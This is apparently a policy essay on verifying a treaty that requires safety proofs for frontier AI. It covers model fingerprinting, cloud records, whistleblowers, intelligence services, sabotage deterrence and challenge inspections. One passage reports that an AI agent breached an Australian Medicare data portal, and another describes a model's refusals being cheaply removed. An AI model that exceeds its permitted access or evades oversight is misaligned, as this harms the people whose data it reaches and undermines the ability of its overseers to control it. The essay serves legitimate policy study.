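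When Parikh applied the method to 96 commercial services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, and the audit cost $7.20. One of the other four was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but identified itself as Gemma 4, a Google model, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma 4's. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the service had disappeared from the marketplace by 20 October. Another was probably the claimed model with its reasoning mode turned off. Several follow-up tests on the remaining two were inconclusive, even though the providers were not states with secrets to protect.

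The method always picks one of the models on its list, so it would match a system that nobody had profiled to the closest model on that list. A provider that knew the questions could also prepare for them. Parikh suggests keeping a changing, secret reserve of questions, but has not tested the idea.

Tests of this kind may also work less well on new models than on the ones their designers used. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint that worked perfectly in development but identified only half of the related pairs among models held back for the final test.

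Sellers often substitute one AI model for another when nobody checks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Researchers had used such resellers in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that passing once does not show which model will handle later requests.

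*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) attributes the difficulty to outsiders' lack of access to the weights and servers. Inspectors could partly compensate by testing often, but false alarms would accumulate. If each test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest services, monthly tests of 1,000 honest services would produce 50 false alarms a month. Repeating the test would clear services flagged by chance, but not those flagged because of unusual settings. A flag is therefore a good reason to request access to the data centre, but a poor basis for accusing a state.

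### What cloud companies can see

Inspectors cannot question a model that serves only a company's or ministry's own staff. If the owner rents its chips, however, the cloud company has records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify who they are, check some of what they do and, in some cases, cut them off. They compare these duties to those of banks, which have to identify customers and report suspicious payments.

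Cloud companies already know whom they bill and have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell training from inference and to estimate how much computing a job used. For example, a customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 100 days could have done about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the invoice alone would justify asking the customer what the hardware was used for.

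Cloud records are much less useful for finding a finished model. A large model can fit on 16 chips, and a customer who rents 16 chips looks like thousands of others. Heim and colleagues say a cloud company might check that a deployed frontier system has a licence or certificate, but that it cannot verify detailed properties of a job, such as the data used in training, without seeing the customer's code and data. The company would need the same access to recognise a particular set of weights, unless the customer agrees to prove which model it is running.

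Many of the most important developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do, so the record keeper may be the developer itself or a close partner. Heim and colleagues would extend the rules to such internal use. The problem would be worse if a ministry used a state-owned cloud.

The legal basis for this has weakened since they wrote. Their main example was President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American chip controls of late 2026 mainly follow the hardware, through export licences and location checks, and do little to reveal who rents a chip once it is installed. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place their main duties on model developers. A treaty body that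 wanted cloud records would probably need the treaty itself to give it access, and enough countries would have to join that customers could not move elsewhere.

### Models that anyone can download

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committees were worried about Chinese influence rather than missing safety proofs, but an inspector looking for unproven models would face the same difficulty.

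A company can download a model without any commercial relationship with its developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's summary of the House report, Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. It had no agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. The delivery company DoorDash told the investigating committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. The committees learned much of this from company documents, briefings and written answers during a seven-month investigation backed by the authority of Congress.

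Download counts are a poor substitute for such inquiries. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), but one downloaded copy may sit unused while another serves millions of people. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes measuring the adoption of open models as "inherently hard".

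Users can also change a model and rename it. The committees cite an assessment of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in which spending about $4,400 cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. A safety proof for the published version would not cover the altered one.

A modified model can sometimes be recognised. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. Inspectors could look for such cases deliberately, since anyone can profile a model whose weights are public. But outsiders could examine Composer 2 only because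 Anysphere sold it to the public, and they could not have examined a copy running on a private server.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These measures would help honest companies make accurate declarations but would not reveal a user who chose not to declare. A proof treaty would therefore do better to treat publishing a model's weights as deployment and require the proof beforehand, because the publisher is one identifiable organisation, while the users may be anywhere. This would not address models that have already been published.

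### Would harmful acts expose a hidden system?

An attack by a hidden system would give its victim a reason to investigate, but the victim might not identify the system quickly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The agent belonged to a known company in a friendly country and was not part of a secret programme. A state hiding an unverified system would have much less reason to come forward, and three months would be long enough for a large hidden site to train a frontier model.

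Investigators can sometimes identify the kind of AI behind an attack more quickly. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the model's name alone would not show who had run it or on whose chips.

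To show that an incident was a treaty violation, inspectors would have to establish that an AI system did the damage, which system it was, who ran it, and that its owner had no valid proof for it. The victim's own logs may trace the incident only to a rented server. Cloud records could help identify who ran the system, and Heim and colleagues mention tracing responsibility after an incident as one use for such records. Inspectors would also have to distinguish violations from crimes committed with open models and accidents involving declared ones, both of which had already happened by late 2026.

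Incidents are likely to expose careless owners more often than careful ones. An owner that values secrecy will avoid uses that attract investigators, unless the system exists only to carry out an attack, in which case detection comes after the harm.

### Models used only for research

Internal research is the least visible use. A laboratory could run an unverified model to write code, design experiments or suggest improvements to its next model, and there would be no public service to test and no victim to complain. Only the results, such as a paper, a product or a better chip design, would leave the laboratory, and its staff could present them as their own work.

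Statistical tests are of little use here. Parikh's method requires the tester to choose the questions, which an outsider with only a finished document cannot do. API-TAIL could show that a text is unlike the certified model's writing, but most human writing is unlike it too. Unusually fast progress might arouse suspicion, although a laboratory can also speed up by hiring more people or using certified models well.

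Detection also depends on how the treaty defines "deployment". If the term meant only public release, a laboratory could legally run an unverified model for its staff, however capable the model was. If it included internal use, the laboratory would be breaking the treaty, but the evidence would be in its own logs, its computing accounts and its staff's memories.

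## What could whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services reveal?

The people who build and run a hidden AI project know things that no sensor records, such as who ordered it and what it is for. Inspectors can learn these things if an employee reports them, someone reveals them in an interview, or a spy obtains them. Baker and colleagues count each route as a full layer of verification, because they think large groups struggle to keep a secret from someone who is systematically looking for it.

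Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services could all cover the four subgoals in the RAND framework. A researcher might know that a running model differs from the declared one, and an electrician might know about an undeclared building. None of the three requires new chips or sensors, and governments already use them all to enforce laws and agreements.

Large AI projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini in lists the developers published. These lists probably leave out people who build, maintain or supply data centres. A state that tampered with chips to defeat technical checks would create more potential informants. One person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing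 chip's design, because it goes through several rounds of approval.

### Protecting a whistleblower from a state

Most whistleblower laws protect employees from their employers. California's SB 53, for example, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Such laws are much less useful under a treaty, because the violator may be the government that runs the police and the courts.

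Encrypted messages offer little protection to a whistleblower whose office is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has compromised, so Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors in person, in a building the inspectors guard. Since a visit could mark someone as an informer, the treaty would require the state to send relevant employees regularly, for visits of equal length, so that whistleblowers would not stand out.

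The state might send the wrong people to interviews. Inspectors could check interviewees against published papers and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. They could not interview everyone, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees.

Some employees will have seen evidence of a violation without recognising it. To help them, the state would load the relevant declarations onto a computer, and each employee would read them with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. An engineer who remembers a large training run in March might find that the declaration shows the chips were idle that month.

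The state is more likely to accept these meetings if their scope is narrow. Both sides would agree beforehand that an employee may describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but may not hand over weights, data or code. They would also agree on what inspectors may ask, so employees could tell the state if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of ways to find covert projects. The proposed model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body would probably collect no penalties from a state, so its members would have to pay into a reward fund in advance. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could attract false accusations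 and suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm a report independently.

Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum could matter more than the money to a scientist with children at home, but it helps only people who can get out of the country.

Scher also suggests that leaders publicly tell their officials to report violations, even ones a superior has ordered. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader hiding a programme could issue the same order insincerely, but it would still give nervous insiders an official reason to talk.

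### How long can a group keep a secret?

Suppose *n* people know about a hidden programme and each has a chance *p* of revealing it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, then:

chance that nobody talks in a year = (1 − p)ⁿ

Over *t* years the exponent becomes *n* × *t*, so 100 people keeping a secret for five years run the same risk of a leak as 500 people keeping it for one. The table gives the chance that nobody leaks the secret within a year.

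| Insiders | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 4 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 37% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 98% |

The first two values of *p* are invented. The third comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which used three real conspiracies to estimate how often insiders expose them. One was the Tuskegee syphilis study, which involved up to 6,700 people and lasted about 25 years before an insider exposed it (ScienceAlert, 2016). That is one exposure in 167,500 person-years, or about six per million person-years.

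An estimate of four in a million for *p* gives 1,000 insiders a 96 per cent chance of keeping a secret for ten years. Grimes's conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable therefore holds only if a small risk of exposure counts as failure. The estimate is deliberately low. According to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*, Grimes overestimated both the number of people involved and how long each secret lasted, which makes *p* look smaller. Those insiders also had no treaty body offering them rewards and asylum. However, the sample can include only exposed conspiracies, which makes *p* look larger.

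Nobody knows the yearly chance that any one insider in a secret AI programme would leak, and the table shows how much depends on it. With 500 insiders, a year without a leak is nearly impossible if that chance is one in 100 and nearly certain if it is four in a million.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak out, which is unlikely in a programme run by a capable security service. The service would choose insiders for their loyalty, watch them all and threaten them with the same punishment, so if one stays silent the others probably will too.

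Using an average leak rate can greatly understate the chance that a programme stays secret. Suppose a programme has 500 insiders, and inspectors think it equally likely to be loosely or tightly run. Each insider has a 1.99 per cent yearly chance of talking in a loose programme and a 0.01 per cent chance in a tight one. The average is 1 per cent, for which the table gives a 0.7 per cent chance that nobody talks in a year. The actual chance is about 48 per cent, because the programme is as likely to be tight as loose, and a tight one has a 95 per cent chance of staying silent.

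Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who could reveal anything useful. A builder may know that a hall has unusual cooling but not that it holds AI chips, and a programmer may believe that the project is declared. Baker and colleagues accept that a state might secure enough loyalty and compartmentalisation that every accomplice would lie, and they say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services would be.

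Leaks may also not be independent because the first could make others more likely. Insiders who see a colleague escape safely with a reward may decide to follow.

AI is likely to make secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of people who need to know them. If automation cut a programme from 500 insiders to 50, with *p* at one in 100, the chance of a year's silence would rise from 0.7 to about 60 per cent. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post whose writer disclaims rigour, considers it viable for a company to hide a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress even without government secrecy.

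Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also raise the idea of requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the person who did it could become a whistleblower.

The number of insiders also depends on the kind of violation. Training spread across many sites would probably involve more people than training in one place, so Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers to remain useful where satellites and chip monitors are less effective. Running a finished but unproven model on a few dozen chips might involve fewer than ten people, in which case whistleblowers would offer little protection even at the highest rate in the table.

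### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews can reach people who don't intend to report anything. Inspectors might ask ten engineers separately what a particular hall was used for in March, then compare the answers with each other and with the declaration. Engineers who lied would have to agree on the details in advance, and Baker and colleagues think they might struggle to be convincing. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

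Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. That would protect the researcher from bullying, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. A treaty would probably need both supervised interviews and the private visits described above.

Inspectors also have to know whom to interview. At a declared data centre they can ask for a staff list, but the staff of a hidden one will not be on any list they receive, so they would have to start with suppliers, builders and former colleagues.

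Better lie detection would make every interview more useful, but today's tools are poor. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) cites an AI model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory by analysing their faces, eyes and head movements. Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field.

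Even if the test were right 98 per cent of the time for liars and honest people alike, failing it would be weak evidence against an individual. If inspectors interviewed 1,000 employees, ten of whom were lying about a hidden site, the test would flag about ten liars and 20 honest employees, so two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent. Scher would therefore use such results only to prompt further investigation, which seems reasonable, since 30 people are much easier to investigate than 1,000.

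Scher lists research on lie detection as one option for verification, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because of the potential for abuse. A government with a reliable lie detector could use it on dissidents, or on its own staff to find anyone planning to talk to inspectors.

### What intelligence services can add

National intelligence is the only one of the three layers that works without the suspected state's cooperation. Agencies could pass on what they learn from human sources, intercepted messages and hacked computers, much as foreign governments or exiles often supplied the first clue in the nuclear cases. Baker and colleagues would leave this to national agencies, because states already spy on one another but would face new risks if they authorised an international body to spy on them. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on countries with stronger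 ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each has good reason to look.

According to Scher, intelligence agencies can monitor known AI developers by intercepting communications, looking for payments for chips or new staff, and talking to people close to the researchers. To find unknown projects, agencies would start with the people and organisations capable of running one. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough that an agency might notice if many left their jobs at once. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, partly because it needs relatively few chips.

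Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, expects AI to make meetings with human sources more dangerous, because security services can use it to search footage from cameras and drones for suspicious patterns. Sources who invent information for money can also use AI to produce plausible stories, documents and photographs. A treaty's whistleblower office would receive such fakes too, which is another reason to pay only for confirmed reports.

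Technical spying is getting easier. The Cipher Brief, a US security news site, reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI to automate attacks on corporate networks.

Mulligan nevertheless argues that human sources will become more valuable. If every major power can intercept messages easily, interception gives none of them much advantage. A state could also hide its real phone calls among ten times as many fabricated ones, and an insider might be the only person who could tell eavesdroppers which were real.

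AI workers may also have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan writes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work, and that some care more about the danger of AI than about which country is ahead. They might be especially willing to report a system that had skipped its safety proof. Their CIA case officer might not understand the report, though, so Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in AI. Mulligan is a practitioner arguing for what agencies should do, and makes few claims about what they are doing now.

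### Deterring hidden projects with the threat of sabotage

Intelligence could also help a state stop a project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers will sabotage any rival AI project that seems to threaten their survival, and that the threat of sabotage will discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each side avoids nuclear war because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state acts before the dangerous system is finished instead of retaliating afterwards.

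*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses that begins with espionage. A state might then covertly degrade the rival's training run, openly attack its data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, and in the extreme case bomb them. The paper argues that rivals should make this ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. It dismisses a voluntary halt to AI development because, without verification and the threat of force, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

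On that reasoning, MAIM could support a treaty that requires safety proofs by giving states a reason to accept inspectors. But a state can sabotage only a project it has found. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the evidence on satellite images supports this only for large sites that nobody is trying to hide.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold's central objection is that rivals mainly watch chips and data centres, but better algorithms or data can produce sudden progress without any visible construction. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior US officials in January 2025. DeepSeek was a known company that published its work, so a secret project would be even harder to follow.

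Arnold also worries about false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Under an inspection treaty, that mistake would lead to an unnecessary visit, but under MAIM it could lead to an attack and retaliation. Spying could also raise tensions, because the access a state needs to monitor a rival's progress also lets it steal the rival's methods. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that there is some level of progress that outsiders can both observe and interrupt in time.

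In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They say that in most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond once AI systems begin to design their successors without human help. They expect espionage to be a starting point, which inspections and chip location checks could later supplement.

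The reply is a fair defence of MAIM as an alternative to an uncontrolled race, since both have the same problem of poor visibility. But it does not show that anyone would detect a hidden project. The months or years cited in the reply help only a rival that knows the process has begun, and a state that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear sabotage.

Another dispute is over how well the threat of sabotage would deter states. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their answer is stronger when rivals already know about the project.

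Governments would also have to reconcile MAIM with protecting their own AI industries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a US policy to deter the theft of model weights and the sabotage of AI infrastructure, both of which MAIM relies on. It reports that no US office is responsible for extending deterrence to such threats.

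## What should happen when a hidden site is suspected?

Most warning signs of a hidden data centre also appear at ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a hidden data centre, and one of them does. A screening method that flags 90 per cent of hidden sites and 1 per cent of ordinary buildings would flag about 100 ordinary buildings and probably the hidden site. A flagged building would therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the hidden site.

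Inspectors can do much better by screening the flagged buildings again with other methods. The table assumes that all the methods have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

| Methods used | Ordinary buildings still on the list, on average | Chance the real site is still on the list | Chance that a listed building is the real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 100% | 0.01% |
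| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

Each round of screening risks ruling out the real site, and the screening methods will rarely be fully independent. A bitcoin mine that looks suspicious in a thermal image will also look suspicious in electricity records, because both reflect the same power use. Inspectors would learn more by combining a thermal image with purchase records or a tip from an employee.

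Visits are expensive and intrusive, so inspectors should visit only the few sites that still look suspicious after screening. A reasonable order is to ask for an explanation, visit at short notice, sample the chips and cables, and only then make a finding.

### Asking for an explanation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1997, has a detailed procedure for suspected violations. Under Article IX, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, which it must give within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask the Executive Council, a committee of 41 members, to obtain a fuller one. The Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence.

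Owners could clear most of the 100 ordinary buildings in the example by explaining their use. The owner of a cold store could show its equipment invoices and invite an inspector to look inside. Inspectors could meanwhile study the remaining buildings more closely, in what Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation. They might assign more analysts and satellites, or interview more people.

The request also warns a guilty state, and ten days is long enough to delete evidence that consists mostly of computer files. An AI treaty could require the state to preserve its logs and leave its chips in place as soon as it receives a request. Inspectors with strong evidence should be able to skip the request. The chemical convention allows this, since it urges members to consult first "whenever possible" but does not require it.

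### Getting inside

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the convention, sets the timetable. The inspected state learns the address at least 12 hours before inspectors land. It may then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing, so five days can pass between the notice and their entry. The visit may last up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it.

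Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over once they reach the perimeter. This works for heavy equipment such as server racks, but not for data. An AI treaty would need to settle disputes over the site's boundaries much faster. Before giving notice, inspectors could also arrange for satellites to watch the exits.

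Scher and colleagues model the challenge inspections in their draft treaty on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. For declared sites, they suggest inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large group of chips within 12 hours. Nobody can guarantee this for an undeclared site, but 12 hours would still be a sensible target.

The full Chemical Weapons Convention timetable would take about three weeks: ten days for the explanation, five for access, three and a half for the visit and three for a preliminary report. A hidden site with 100,000 H100 equivalents could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days.

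### What inspectors could settle in a day

| Question | Time needed | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the building hold AI chips, and roughly how many? | Hours | Entry to every hall |
| Are the chips in the treaty's registry? | A day, for a sample | Serial numbers and signed replies from the chips |
| Could the chips work together on one large job? | A day | A view of the cables between racks |
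| Does the model stored there match a proven one? | A day | The owner's help in computing its fingerprint |
| What were the chips doing last month? | Weeks, if it is possible at all | Logs that the owner could not have altered |

Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers. If a team needs five minutes per server, it would take 104 hours to check them all, which is longer than the 84 hours the chemical rules allow. The team could instead check a random sample of 60 servers in five hours. If at least 5 per cent of the servers differed from what the owner had said, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

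The network cables would show whether the chips could train a large model together or only do smaller jobs and inference. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and generators that bypass the meters, and could compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

Checking a model file would also be quick. At one gigabyte a second, a computer would take about 17 minutes to read a terabyte of weights and compute their fingerprint. As at a declared site, a match would not show that the chips had been running that file.

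A hidden site's past work is the hardest thing to establish. Inspectors could not re-run its jobs, because its owner would not have committed to any record of them. At first, they may not even be able to tell whether the work involved AI. Baker and colleagues suggest classifying it from the code or the way data moves between chips. Where the work is not sensitive, inspectors could examine it directly.

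Inspectors might need only a day to establish that a state has a large undeclared stock of chips, which is already a violation. But proving that the site trained or ran an unverified system could take months, or depend on a staff member talking to inspectors.

### How many visits a year?

Governments have argued before about how many inspections a treaty should allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations in early 1963 on a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

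Daley points out that each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's estimate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the number was only part of the reason they failed to agree. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed on-site inspectors.

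In the example of the 10,000 buildings, one round of screening leaves about 100 suspects. Seven random visits would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the hidden site, and three would have less than 3 per cent. Two independent rounds would usually leave only one or two suspects, so three or seven visits would be enough. Both sides would gain more from a second screening method than from four extra visits.

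A quota also leaves open how much inspectors may see on each visit. In *Trust but Quantify*, a study for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) stress that some verification tools are stronger than others. Three visits with access to every hall could reveal more than seven limited to the reception area.

Rivals have managed to agree on inspection quotas since 1963. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. But it expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper also finds that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, so this would be a poor time to ask for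 inspections more intrusive than New START's.

### A power that nobody has used

By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection under it, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members have instead asked the OPCW, which runs the convention, for improvised missions in several countries, including Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

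The OPCW (2025) told its members that its staff cannot start any investigation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state has to make the accusation, and states have often preferred other responses. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

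Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied a database of 33 arms-control treaties for the Alva Myrdal Centre. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, they write that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. They want an AI treaty to have automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in computing data from sources such as power grids, chip exports and cloud services could prompt an inspection without any state making an accusation.

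That would remove the need for an accuser but would not reduce false alarms. A trigger with the error rate in the example would send inspectors to 100 innocent buildings. It would work better if an anomaly automatically prompted a request for an explanation, and an unsatisfactory answer led to a visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

An inspectorate also has to stay ready to use a power it rarely uses. In May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. Most OPCW inspectors must leave after seven years, although the organisation can now rehire some of them. AI inspectors would be harder to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000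 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Are inspectors spies?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet territory held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War. States have reason to fear AI inspections too, because inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how a rival trains its models or where its systems are vulnerable.

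Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse because better analysis detects more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data. If states respond by restricting access, doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more access. Daley also points out that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

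The chemical convention provides for managed access, and describes it in more detail than the nuclear Protocol does. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

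Computers are incidental to an inspection of a chemical plant, but they are the main thing to inspect in a data centre. If the owner logged them all off, inspectors could still count the chips but would learn almost nothing about the models. The duty to offer inspectors another way to check would therefore matter more than the right to keep things hidden.

Cryptographic proofs like FlashProve's could provide that alternative. An article in Lawfare argues that such methods would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could return only a yes or no. More detailed results would help inspectors with unclear cases, but a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm.

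Simpler rules would also help. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that early inspections could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors could keep the cameras proposed by Scher and Thiergart pointed at the chips. Baker and colleagues would let the owner open a random sample of the inspectors' devices to look for hidden functions.

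Some of the fear is about who the inspectors are. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The accuser may send an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the final report records the refusal. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries without leading AI companies make better inspectors, because they have no companies to favour and no rival programme that would benefit from stolen secrets. It proposes Australia but admits that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

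The United States also limits inspectors. The law implementing its Additional Protocol, reproduced on the legal site CounselStack, requires a separate written notice to the owner for every visit, giving the purpose, the reason for choosing that place and the inspectors' names. Inspectors may not see pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Protocol requires it. The American version of the Protocol also lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance.

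Those limits do little harm in the nuclear case, because nobody was relying on the Protocol to find a secret American weapons programme. Under an AI treaty they could cripple inspections, because training logs and code are research data, and a government could describe almost any data centre with a military customer as a national security site. China would presumably claim the same exemptions, and inspectors would then be unable to enter the places that most worried each side.

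### What does a refusal prove?

A state may refuse an inspection because it is hiding a violation or because it is protecting legitimate secrets. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation if innocent states rarely refuse.

Suppose two rounds of screening have left a building with a 45 per cent chance of being the hidden site, and that a guilty state would refuse a visit nine times in ten. If an innocent state would refuse three times in ten, a refusal raises the chance to about 71 per cent. If it would refuse only three times in a hundred, a refusal raises the chance to about 96 per cent. Managed access protects secrets and so removes most of an innocent state's reasons for refusing, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of a hidden site.

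A treaty can also make refusing an inspection an offence in itself. Under the IAEA's system, a state that fails to submit to safeguards is already in non-compliance (Panda and McKeon, *Trust, but P(verify)*, 2026), and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI. Other states could then respond without proving what was in the building. They would still not know how serious the violation was, as happened with North Korea's plutonium after it refused a special inspection in 1993.

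The draft by Scher and colleagues penalizes refusal at declared sites by letting the treaty body block a training run if inspectors cannot see enough of its data. A treaty that requires safety proofs could go further and suspend permits for a state's declared systems until inspectors enter the suspected site. That would put pressure on a government with a large AI industry, but it would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

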